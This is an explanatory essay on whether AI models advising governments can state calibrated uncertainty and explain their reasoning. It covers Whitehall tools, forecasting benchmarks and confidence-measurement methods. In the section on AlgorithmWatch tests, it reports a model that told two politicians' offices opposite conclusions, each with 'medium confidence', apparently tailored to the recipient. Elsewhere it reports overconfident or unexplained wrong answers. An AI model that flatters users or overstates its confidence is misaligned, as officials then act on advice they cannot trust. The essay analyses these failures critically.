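# AI advice on public policy: can it state its uncertainty and explain its reasoning, and what limits this?

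## What AI advisers do in government and what is asked of them

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are AI systems that are trained on text and answer in ordinary language. Ministers and civil servants use them to look things up, summarise long documents, draft papers and suggest what a government should do. Members of the public use the models to find out which rules apply to them.

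Some of this work is clerical, but some of it touches contested policy questions, where informed people disagree about the facts, the likely effects or the values at stake. A human adviser on such a question has to tell the minister how sure she is and why. People now expect the same of the model, and the US federal government requires the models it buys to acknowledge uncertainty. It is less obvious than the requirement implies that a model can do this, or that doing so helps the reader.

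### Who uses the models, and for what

The British government is fairly open about its AI tools. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, an early 2025 paper from the Institute for Government, a think tank, described several then in use in Whitehall. Redbox summarised policy papers for more than 1,000 users. Consult grouped replies to public consultations, a thousand times faster than human analysts by the government's own account. Parlex helped the teams in charge of a bill plan its passage through Parliament.

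At a civil service event in late 2024, staff showed Redbox reading a document about problems with the National Grid and collecting ideas for fixing them from a report by Ofgem, the energy regulator. The result was technically a summary, but a short list of ideas is also advice when someone has asked for ideas. The Institute for Government reported that officials increasingly use models to go from the evidence to a suggested intervention.

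The tools change fast. By summer 2025 Redbox had over 6,000 users, who sent it 30,000 messages a week, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, an interim study by the German and Swiss advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. By October the government was winding Redbox down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become free to many departments. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Justice agreed with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise.

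Little is known about what people in government type into these tools. *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to get seven ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. In one, he asked why small and medium businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The government refused broader requests as vexatious. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots, mainly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He asks for a structure and a few more ideas, thinks, and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. AlgorithmWatch finds it hard to see how those hours fall outside that function.

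The tariff rates that the Trump administration announced in April 2025 may have come from a chatbot's advice. The rates looked odd, and observers worked out a formula that reproduced them. Several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked how to fix a trade deficit, but warned that it was crude and risky. AlgorithmWatch admits that nobody can prove the link. If the administration did get the formula from a chatbot, the warnings had no effect because whoever copied the formula left them out.

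In all these cases the model gives written advice, and a person reads it and makes the decision. A model that rejects a housing benefit claim or awards a contract is instead deciding a case, and the person or firm affected may want to challenge the result. Diella, the "AI minister" that Albania designed to handle public procurement, is closer to this second role. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an official who only skims a draft before approving it still formally makes the decision, and many rules that require a "human in the loop" require no more than that.

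### A congestion charge, taken apart

Suppose a city council asks a model whether to adopt a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. It looks like one question. It contains at least four:

1. A fact: how much traffic enters the centre now?
2. A forecast: if the council adopts the charge, will traffic fall by at least 10% within a year?
3. A counterfactual: how much traffic would there have been in that year without the charge?
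4. A value question: is the burden on low-income drivers fair?

The fact already has an answer, in the council's traffic counts if it keeps them, and a model that gets it wrong has simply made an error. Nobody knows the answer to the forecast yet, so the honest reply is a probability, and in a year the counters will settle it. (That only works if the council goes ahead. If it drops the idea, nobody ever finds out whether the forecast was any good.)

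The counterfactual is harder to establish. Suppose traffic falls by 12%, as forecast, but would have fallen by 7% anyway because fuel prices rose that year or a big employer moved out. Then the charge accounts for only about 5 points of the drop, and the council overestimates its effect if it credits the charge with all 12. Nobody can observe what traffic would have been without the charge, so it can only ever be estimated, by comparison with similar cities or earlier trends.

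The value question has factual pieces too, such as how many low-income people drive in and whether the buses could carry them instead. Two councillors could know all of these facts and still disagree, because one thinks that whoever causes congestion should pay for it, and the other thinks it is wrong to charge everyone the same fee when incomes differ. Telling them that the charge is "70% likely to be fair" would not answer either of them, because they disagree about what is fair.

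An AI adviser may well reply in a single paragraph, in the same tone throughout, that on balance the evidence supports a charge, with some exemptions. The Institute for Government worries that an official who starts from such a draft may not ask whether it has put some political principles above others, and that the minister then gets a recommendation containing assumptions that conflict with her own views.

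### Confidence, reasons and reliance

A model's stated confidence is the probability it attaches to a claim, such as "70%" or "very likely". The model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the claims prove true, so that about 70% of the claims given 70% are true. This can only be checked over many claims, not from one forecast about one city. Calibration also isn't enough to make a forecast useful. If charges like this one work in six cities out of ten, a model that gives every council a 60% chance of success is calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish the cities where the charge will work from those where it won't.

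An explanation is the text that gives reasons for an answer. It is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the answer, whether or not they are good reasons. If the model recommends the charge because the councillor's question sounded keen on it, but then writes several sound paragraphs about air quality, its explanation is unfaithful even though the reasons it gives are good. A faithful explanation would have been "I recommend this because you seem to want it", although that is a bad reason to recommend the charge.

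Reliance means acting on advice or agreeing with it, which is different from saying that one trusts it. An official can say in a survey that he distrusts chatbots and still paste their text into a briefing.

Trust ratings are easy to collect, but trust in AI advice is worth having only where the advice deserves it. Suppose an AI makes a hundred recommendations and eighty are right. An official who accepts them all lets twenty mistakes through. A more selective official accepts seventy of the right ones and five of the wrong ones. He agrees with the AI less often and rejects ten good recommendations, but he lets through only a quarter as many mistakes. For most policy work he is the better official, because he is better at discrimination, the ability to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Raising his trust without improving that ability would only push him towards accepting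 everything.

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that users tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems, either because they miss the signs of an error or because they think the system is more reliable than their own judgement. Computer Weekly summarised the report in *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

### What the developers ask of their models

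OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Some of its rules are absolute, and the rest are defaults. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), also from OpenAI, divides these defaults into two levels. Hints from the context can override guideline-level defaults, such as tone, but only an explicit instruction can override user-level defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, because the company does not want them to "quietly drift based on vibes".

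OpenAI's Model Spec used to rank expressing uncertainty among its weaker instructions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the sections of the February 2025 version, with "Assume an objective point of view" at user level and "Express uncertainty" at guideline level. Under that ranking, a model could drop the caveats for an official who wrote curtly and seemed to want a yes or no, even if the official had not asked it to. OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to its *Model Release Notes*, on 18 August 2026 it added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified what a model should do with a false or unsupported premise.

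A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026, organizing the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI wants its models to be transparent about what they know and do not know, and to help users make their own decisions.

Objectivity on contested topics remains one of the firmer defaults. Users and developers may ask for a particular perspective, but Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) notes that the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the person wants to hear. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on deference to government agencies. The good answer reports what supporters and critics of the decision argue, while the bad one opens by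 blaming the court's conservative majority for making agencies' work harder. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which reproduces the example, thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. That seems right here, since hardly anyone would defend the bad answer. The council faces a harder question, which is how much room the model should give the drivers' case if the evidence leans the other way.

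OpenAI has committed never to use system messages, the standing instructions that users normally don't see, to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That commitment doesn't cover the tools that governments and their contractors build on commercial models, as they did with Redbox, because the builder writes the system messages for those tools. If the builder asks for slanted answers, the Model Spec allows the model to comply, and the official using the tool may never know.

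Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a counterpart that it calls a constitution. thezvi says OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened this difference.

All of this is aspirational, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. It names calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques. Customers also influence how many caveats models give. In March 2026, OpenAI advertised an update to one of its ChatGPT models, GPT-5.3 Instant, as having fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends, in response to user feedback. Many caveats are padding, but someone still has to judge which ones.

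Small tests by AlgorithmWatch suggest how far AI advisers' behaviour can stray from the ideal. In one, a policy analyst asks a model for replies to two politicians' offices before a German parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. Both offices ask what the evidence most strongly supports and want to acknowledge uncertainties. The model's reply to the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, was that the evidence favours strong regulation, while its reply to the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, was that the evidence favours caution about sweeping regulation. Both replies gave "medium confidence".

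Those two statements can't both be right, and the confidence label gave neither reader any warning. The test has weaknesses. Each email also set out the sender's own worries, so the party name may have had nothing to do with the reversal, and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The group says the reversal did not happen every time.

Another of its tests changed only the source of an argument. A case for nuclear power scored 0.78 out of 1 when attributed to a university economics institute and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which normally opposes nuclear power. The model judged the second attribution implausible and lowered the argument's score. Many people would instead raise it, reasoning that an argument good enough to persuade an opponent must have some merit.

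### How often models admit that they do not know

The Open Data Institute, a research body in London, has tested a more basic duty, declining to answer when one doesn't know. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) scraped 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website, and used a language model to turn them into 22,066 questions that a member of the public might ask about subjects such as benefits, tax and immigration, each with an expected answer. The researchers put 7,355 questions to most of the models and 500 to the ChatGPT models. Computer Weekly's figure of more than 22,000 prompts is the size of the full collection.

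They tested eleven models: Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi K2, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, and ChatGPT in its 4o, 4.1, 5.2 and o3 versions. The models declined to answer, or said they did not know, in between 0 and 1.6% of cases. The true rates may be lower, because the software that detected such replies wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150. When the models worked without sample answers to imitate, only Kimi K2, at 1.4%, was clearly above that error rate.

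The models' answers were often good. The score ran from 0 to 1 and combined the share of a model's claims that the expected answer supported with the share of the expected facts that the model covered. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96, but a minority of poor answers pulled its average down to 0.81. It declined only one question in 500. Some errors would have cost people money. For instance, Computer Weekly lists a false answer from Llama 3.1 8B that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order.

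Although the models rarely said "I don't know", they may have expressed uncertainty in other ways. Majithia and colleagues counted an answer with a disclaimer, such as advice to check with an expert, as an ordinary answer. They also counted a reply that presented two opposing perspectives as a failure to answer, which is sensible for a question about a benefits rule but would be unreasonable for one about whether a congestion charge is fair.

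There is also reason to doubt the scores. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the best average, 0.87, while making about 17 more claims per answer than the reference text contained. The reference answers average 499 characters, too few to hold many facts. Either the model repeated itself a lot, or the judge, a small language model, was lenient.

The models tested are also out of date. OpenAI withdrew 4o and 4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, eight days after the date on the paper, and by July its flagship there was GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models may admit ignorance more often, and a model that can search gov.uk has less need to, but the researchers left search for later work. They suspect the figures were low because a company in a competitive market may lose business if its product is visibly fallible, and that incentive remains. They also point out that a model that declines to answer too often is no use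 to the public.

Every question in the collection has an official answer on a government web page, as does the council's question about its traffic count. The council's traffic forecast has no such answer, so a model's answer of "70%" can be checked only by waiting a year and counting the cars.

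## How a stated probability is checked against events

Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that a congestion charge will cut traffic by at least 10%, and a year later traffic has fallen by 4%. The estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and this was one of the three cases in ten where the cut would be smaller. The council can't tell which from a single outcome, and a fall of 12% would not have proved the estimate right either. Checking a stated probability requires many forecasts and a rule for scoring them together.

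### Scoring forecasts together

In symbols, an adviser is calibrated if, for every probability p that it states:

P(event happens | stated probability is p) = p

Expected calibration error measures how far an adviser's stated probabilities are from how often the events happen. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models' answers to test questions, and it works the same way for events. The scorer sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). For each bin, she calculates the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. She then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts.

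For example, an adviser might assign 80% to each of ten forecasts, of which six come true. All ten fall in one bin, so the calibration error is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. This error doesn't show whether the adviser was too confident or not confident enough, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy and equals 20 percentage points in this example.

The Brier score is calculated from each forecast separately. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Each of the adviser's six successes adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the total, and each of the four failures adds 0.8² = 0.64. The total is 2.8, and dividing by the ten forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.28. If the adviser had said 60% every time, the score would have been 0.24. Even saying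 50% every time would have done better than the adviser did, with a score of 0.25.

An adviser can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance is q and the adviser says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Developers can also train models with such rules.

The Brier score also splits into parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability, and write b for the base rate, the share of all the events that happened. Then:

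Brier score = calibration term − resolution + b(1 − b)

The calibration term is the average squared gap between the probability the adviser stated for each group and how often the events in that group occurred. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often events occurred in each group and the base rate. It is large when the adviser has separated likely events from unlikely ones. The last term depends only on the events, so no adviser can change it.

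Suppose that ten cities adopt a congestion charge and it works in six of them. The base rate b is 0.6, so b(1 − b) is 0.24. Five advisers could have scored as follows, assuming for the last two, who each gave five cities a higher probability than the other five, that the charge worked in four of the higher-probability cities and two of the others.

| What the adviser said | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
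|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to all ten cities | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 50% to all ten | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% to all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% to five, 40% to five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 95% to five, 25% to five | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 0.2225 |

The adviser who always says 60% has a perfect calibration term but no resolution. The adviser in the last row gives high probabilities that are too high and low ones that are too low, with a calibration error of 0.15. Its advice is still more useful because it separates the promising cities from the others. A government that judged its models only on calibration would wrongly rank the first adviser higher.

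### How many forecasts it takes

The adviser that gave ten events an 80% chance each, of which six happened, looks overconfident but may just have been unlucky. Even if its probabilities were right, the share of events that happen would vary from one set of ten to the next, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 0.13. The observed share of 0.6 is about 1.6 standard errors below 0.8. A perfectly calibrated adviser would see six or fewer of the ten events happen about one time in eight.

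If thirty of fifty forecasts made at 80% come true, the share is still 60%, but the standard error falls to about 0.057. The shortfall is about 3.5 standard errors, and a calibrated adviser would do that badly in only about one in a thousand sets of fifty. Fifty forecasts are enough here because the gap is so large. If 75% came true instead, it would take 256 forecasts for the shortfall to reach two standard errors.

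Small samples also distort the calibration error. Over ten forecasts at 80%, a perfectly calibrated adviser will show an error of about 0.1 on average, by chance. A vendor's claim of a low calibration error, or a critic's claim of a high one, therefore means little without the number of forecasts behind it.

### Why policy forecasts are hard to check

Few councils make fifty comparable decisions. A council that made four big transport decisions a year would need over twelve years to reach fifty, and it would have replaced the model many times by then. It could test the current model on past decisions instead, but the test is fair only if the outcomes came after the model's training data ended. London's congestion charge began in 2003, for example, so the training data probably includes how it turned out.

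The council's decision also limits which forecasts can be checked. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) separates forecasts for conditions that can occur from forecasts for "counterfactual" conditions that nobody will observe, and notes that the forecast itself can affect which conditions are counterfactual. If councils adopt a charge only where the model gives it a good chance of working, only the optimistic forecasts can be compared with outcomes, and nobody will find out if the forecasts for the other cities were far too pessimistic. A forecast can also change its own outcome. For example, a council told that a charge has a 40% chance of working might add buses that make it work.

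If a council does adopt the charge, researchers can only estimate what traffic would have been without it, but they can still score the model against that estimate. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for Weibo Annotations, a crowdsourced fact-checking scheme on a Chinese social network. The researchers fitted a statistical model to data from before each of five policy events to estimate what activity would have been without the policy. If actual activity was within 20% of that estimate, the right answer was "stable"; otherwise it was "increase" or "decrease". This is a reasonable method, but a language model's correct answer can be marked wrong because the estimate is off. The researchers also chose the 20% threshold after looking at how evenly it divided the answers.

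Other tests ask for a direction instead of a probability. The prompts in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) describe a real policy and ask what would have happened to some outcome without it. The model must finish with "increase", "decrease" or "no significant change". These answers can show whether the model gets the direction right, but not whether it is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

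The sample-size calculation above also assumed that the cases were independent. The forty questions in *No Note Is an Island* share five events and have overlapping time windows, so they contain less information than forty separate policies would. In the worst case, fifty forecasts fall into five blocks of ten, and the forecasts within each block all succeed or fail together. Thirty successes out of fifty then count as three out of five, which is only 1.1 standard errors below 80%. Forecasts about congestion charges would have some of this problem too, because a jump in fuel prices cuts traffic in every city at once and makes every forecast of a fall look accurate that year.

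### AI systems against human forecasters

Elections, prices and company announcements are much easier to check, and AI systems have become very good at forecasting them. The main ongoing test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and these often concern one-off events. Software generates the rest from data series such as economic statistics.

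In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Models had by then overtaken the median member of the public. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap with superforecasters at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026.

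The gap with superforecasters seems to have closed sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. An official using a chatbot has nothing comparable, although Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

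"Cannot distinguish" is a weaker claim than "equal", because a small sample can fail to reveal a real difference, just as six out of ten was not enough to show that the adviser was overconfident. The test against Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41, which is hardly any evidence of a difference. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, which leaves more room for a real difference that there was too little data to show.

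Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has disputed the claims of parity. In April 2026 its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI. It also noted that three of the four DeepMind models that had passed the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March had since dropped back. By July Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which weakens the first objection. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects more convincingly that the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024. The newest systems have never answered the same questions as them, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that this adjustment grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round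 of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and automated forecasters, which it calls bots, the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the spring 2026 tournament, in which ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' questions. The ten bots with the best results on the other questions formed a team. If an event happens, the bot team scores 100 times the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the professionals' probability, so zero means a draw. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, they had averaged −20.03.

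If the professionals gave 70% to something that then happened, a score of −1.25 means the bots gave it about 69%, and a score of −20.03 means they gave it about 57%. The professionals may still be slightly better. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and the professionals outscored the bot team on 64% of the questions, but the bot team often won by larger margins.

Forecasting the base rate is a useful strategy in these tournaments too. In spring, 67% of Metaculus' yes-or-no questions ended in "no", close to the site's usual 70%. Someone who knew nothing about the news and gave every question a 33% chance of "yes" would have been calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.22.

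On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the winning AI in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions looked at most four months ahead. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies says such tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

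AI systems now forecast near-term political and economic events about as well as very good human forecasters, and at far lower cost. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Mantic, another forecasting start-up, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

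### From predicting events to predicting what a policy does

A council also needs to know what will happen if it adopts the charge, and skill at predicting what will happen may not carry over to such conditional questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on them. The institute's staff expected gradual improvement and thought that the AIs were still behind top superforecasters.

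Even a good conditional forecast may mislead the council. Suppose that cities tend to adopt congestion charges just after opening a new metro line, and that traffic then falls in most of them. A forecaster who predicted this would be right, but the metro may have caused the drop. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI could get closer to the causal answer by forecasting outcomes under many combinations of conditions and changing only one condition. To test this, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because it lets them do what they can't do with a real city: reload a saved game, change a single decision and see what difference it makes.

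A model that is well calibrated on one subject may also be poorly calibrated on another. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes when a quantity's growth was accelerating and might suddenly change course, as happens in epidemics and financial markets. City traffic rarely grows like an epidemic, but a new charge is meant to break the existing trend. A model that has done well on steady series has not been tested on such breaks.

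Experiments offer the best check on causal forecasts, because a control group shows roughly what would have happened without the policy. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and finds the model about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that had not appeared before GPT-4's training data ended, so it was not just due to memorized results.

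But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, puts its predictions at around twice the real size. A model with that flaw can correctly predict which of two council leaflets will persuade more drivers to take the bus, yet badly overestimate how many will. Field experiments, which study what people do in real settings, are closer to policy than surveys are. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 of them, but the results were so skewed that the average is a poor guide to any one experiment.

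The newest evidence is stronger. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (November 2026), Vivalt gave models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to predict the results. The models had no internet access, and each was tested only on papers that came out after its training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was eligible for 862 of the 1,459 questions in the main sample, which covered 36 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 100 points.

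That error is small, but most of the effects were small too. A benchmark that predicted each paper's effect as the average of the effects in the other papers had a median error of 0.082. Astra's mean squared error was about 40% lower than the benchmark's. This is a real improvement, but the experiments are still needed. Vivalt's comparison included no human forecasters.

She also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the oldest OpenAI model in the study, the figure was 65.3%. Wider ranges also tended to go with larger errors, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard the result was to predict. Coverage alone would not show this, because an adviser could contain the right share of results by giving every study the same range.

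The sample includes only studies with detailed plans and results that matched the questions closely, and Vivalt notes that these may be the most predictable ones. Of the 39 papers she started with, 37 used some form of randomisation. The other two, one on school phone bans and one on limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, compared places with and without the policy. A congestion charge would need a similar comparison, since a council can't randomly choose which drivers pay it.

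### Which parts of the congestion charge this covers

These tests are most relevant to whether traffic will fall by at least 10% within a year, since that question has a date and a number, like those in the tournaments. But its forecast period is three times as long as the Metaculus Cup's, and the outcome depends on the council going ahead with the charge. The tournament scores are therefore a reason to take the model's 70% seriously, but they don't show that 70% is the right number. The tests aren't relevant to how much traffic enters the centre now, which the council can look up, or to whether the charge is fair, which no outcome will settle.

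Vivalt's results are the most relevant evidence on whether models can predict the counterfactual, traffic without the charge, but their relevance is limited. They show that models can often predict how a well-described intervention affects the people in an experiment. This ability is mostly untested for a whole city, where drivers switch routes and businesses change their delivery times.

The council could at least make the model's advice easier to check by asking for two forecasts before it votes, one for traffic with the charge and one for traffic without it, and recording both. Whichever way it votes, it can check one of them against traffic counts a year later. A single council would learn little from this, but if fifty councils asked the same model the same questions, they could have a usable record within a year or so, including forecasts for the cities that rejected the charge. They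 would have to allow for fuel prices and anything else that affected traffic in all fifty cities at once.

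## Where a model's confidence comes from and how training changes it

The model's answer to the council gives a congestion charge a 70% chance of cutting traffic by at least 10%. The model generates that "70%" the same way as the rest of the answer, one small piece of text at a time, so the figure may not come from a calculation. How informative it is depends on how the developer trained the model and how the council asked. Researchers can also measure a model's confidence in two other ways, and the three methods can give very different numbers for the same answer.

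### Three ways to measure confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the council asks for a yes or no on whether the charge will work, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7, its token confidence in "Yes" is 0.7. For longer answers, researchers combine the probabilities of all the tokens, often with a geometric mean so that long answers don't score lower just for being long.

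Token confidence measures how likely a model is to write particular words, given the text before them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to four sets of questions and measured the token confidence of each answer after different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Accuracy was the same in both cases because the answers were identical.

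Reasoning distorts token confidence too. Once a model has written "so the answer is yes", it gives the answer "Yes" a probability near 1, however weak the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues met this problem in their calibration study, and they could not get usable token probabilities from GPT-o3 or DeepSeek's models.

Most users only see stated confidence, which they can get just by asking. But a model can write a plausible number that has little to do with its chance of being right. If it gives 95% confidence for both the year London's charge began and its forecast of next year's traffic, the numbers don't help the council decide which answer to check.

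The third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Because the wording will vary, researchers first group the answers by meaning, so that "2003" and "it started in February 2003" count as the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures how widely the answers spread over these groups. In its simplest form, with s as the share of answers in each group, it is:

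H = −Σ s ln s

If eight of ten answers mean 2003 and two mean 2005, H is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. H is 0 if all ten agree and about 2.3 if all ten differ.

Asking a model the same question several times works well for detecting random guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who asked only once would have seen a precise date with no sign of doubt.

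Repeating a question doesn't expose a mistake the model makes every time. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, never the correct 1. This may be partly because the model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letters, which affects every attempt. If it had answered "2" all ten times, the entropy would have been zero and the answer still wrong. Similarly, if most of a model's training text about congestion charges comes from cities where they worked, the model may give the council the same overoptimistic forecast ten times in a row.

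### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. They gave eleven models six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and asked for a probability with each answer. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

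The models were overconfident on the law school puzzles, where they got only 58.6% right. But all except the smallest model were underconfident on the science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

These tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built LifeEval, which keeps the task the same and changes only the difficulty. The model gets a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the real probability was 92.0%.

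People show the same pattern. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence responds to difficulty, but less than accuracy does. This suggests that the same model could be underconfident about a benefits rule that appeared many times in its training data and overconfident in forecasting next year's traffic.

Models trained to reason before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models. Their stated confidence also correlated more strongly with the real probability, at 0.94 compared with 0.48. The researchers excluded 54 replies containing phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring them.

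None of these models was newer than mid-2025. For the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between confidence and accuracy varies widely by task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested it on question answering, where its stated confidence was about 98% and its accuracy about 82%. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested the Ultra version on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate of its chance of proving or disproving each one was 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%.

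The mathematics result looks the worst, partly because of how the test was designed. The model chose the conjectures itself, keeping those it gave at least a 50% chance, and this selection favours conjectures whose difficulty it has underestimated. Even so, its Brier score of 0.351 was much worse than the score of about 0.09 it would have got by saying 10% every time. A government that asks a model to pick the most promising policy ideas makes the same kind of selection, so it should expect the model to be somewhat overconfident about the ideas it picks.

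Anthropic's models tend less towards overconfidence in these tests. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material. On the portraits, it was 5.7 points underconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score (0.103) in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) and was underconfident on all four types of question. Larger models and longer reasoning generally improved calibration in that benchmark, but newer models were not always better. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than all of these, gave well-calibrated ranges in Vivalt's study.

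Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, argue that the weakest models are the most overconfident, as the psychological effect predicts for people. Their argument depends mostly on one model, Kimi K2, which stated 95.7% confidence and got 23.3% right. On one multiple-choice test it got only 6.6%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the study's software probably misread its answers. The confidence data look wrong too. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study reports an average of 99.5 and a standard deviation of 16.1, a combination that is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100.

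### Better information inside the model

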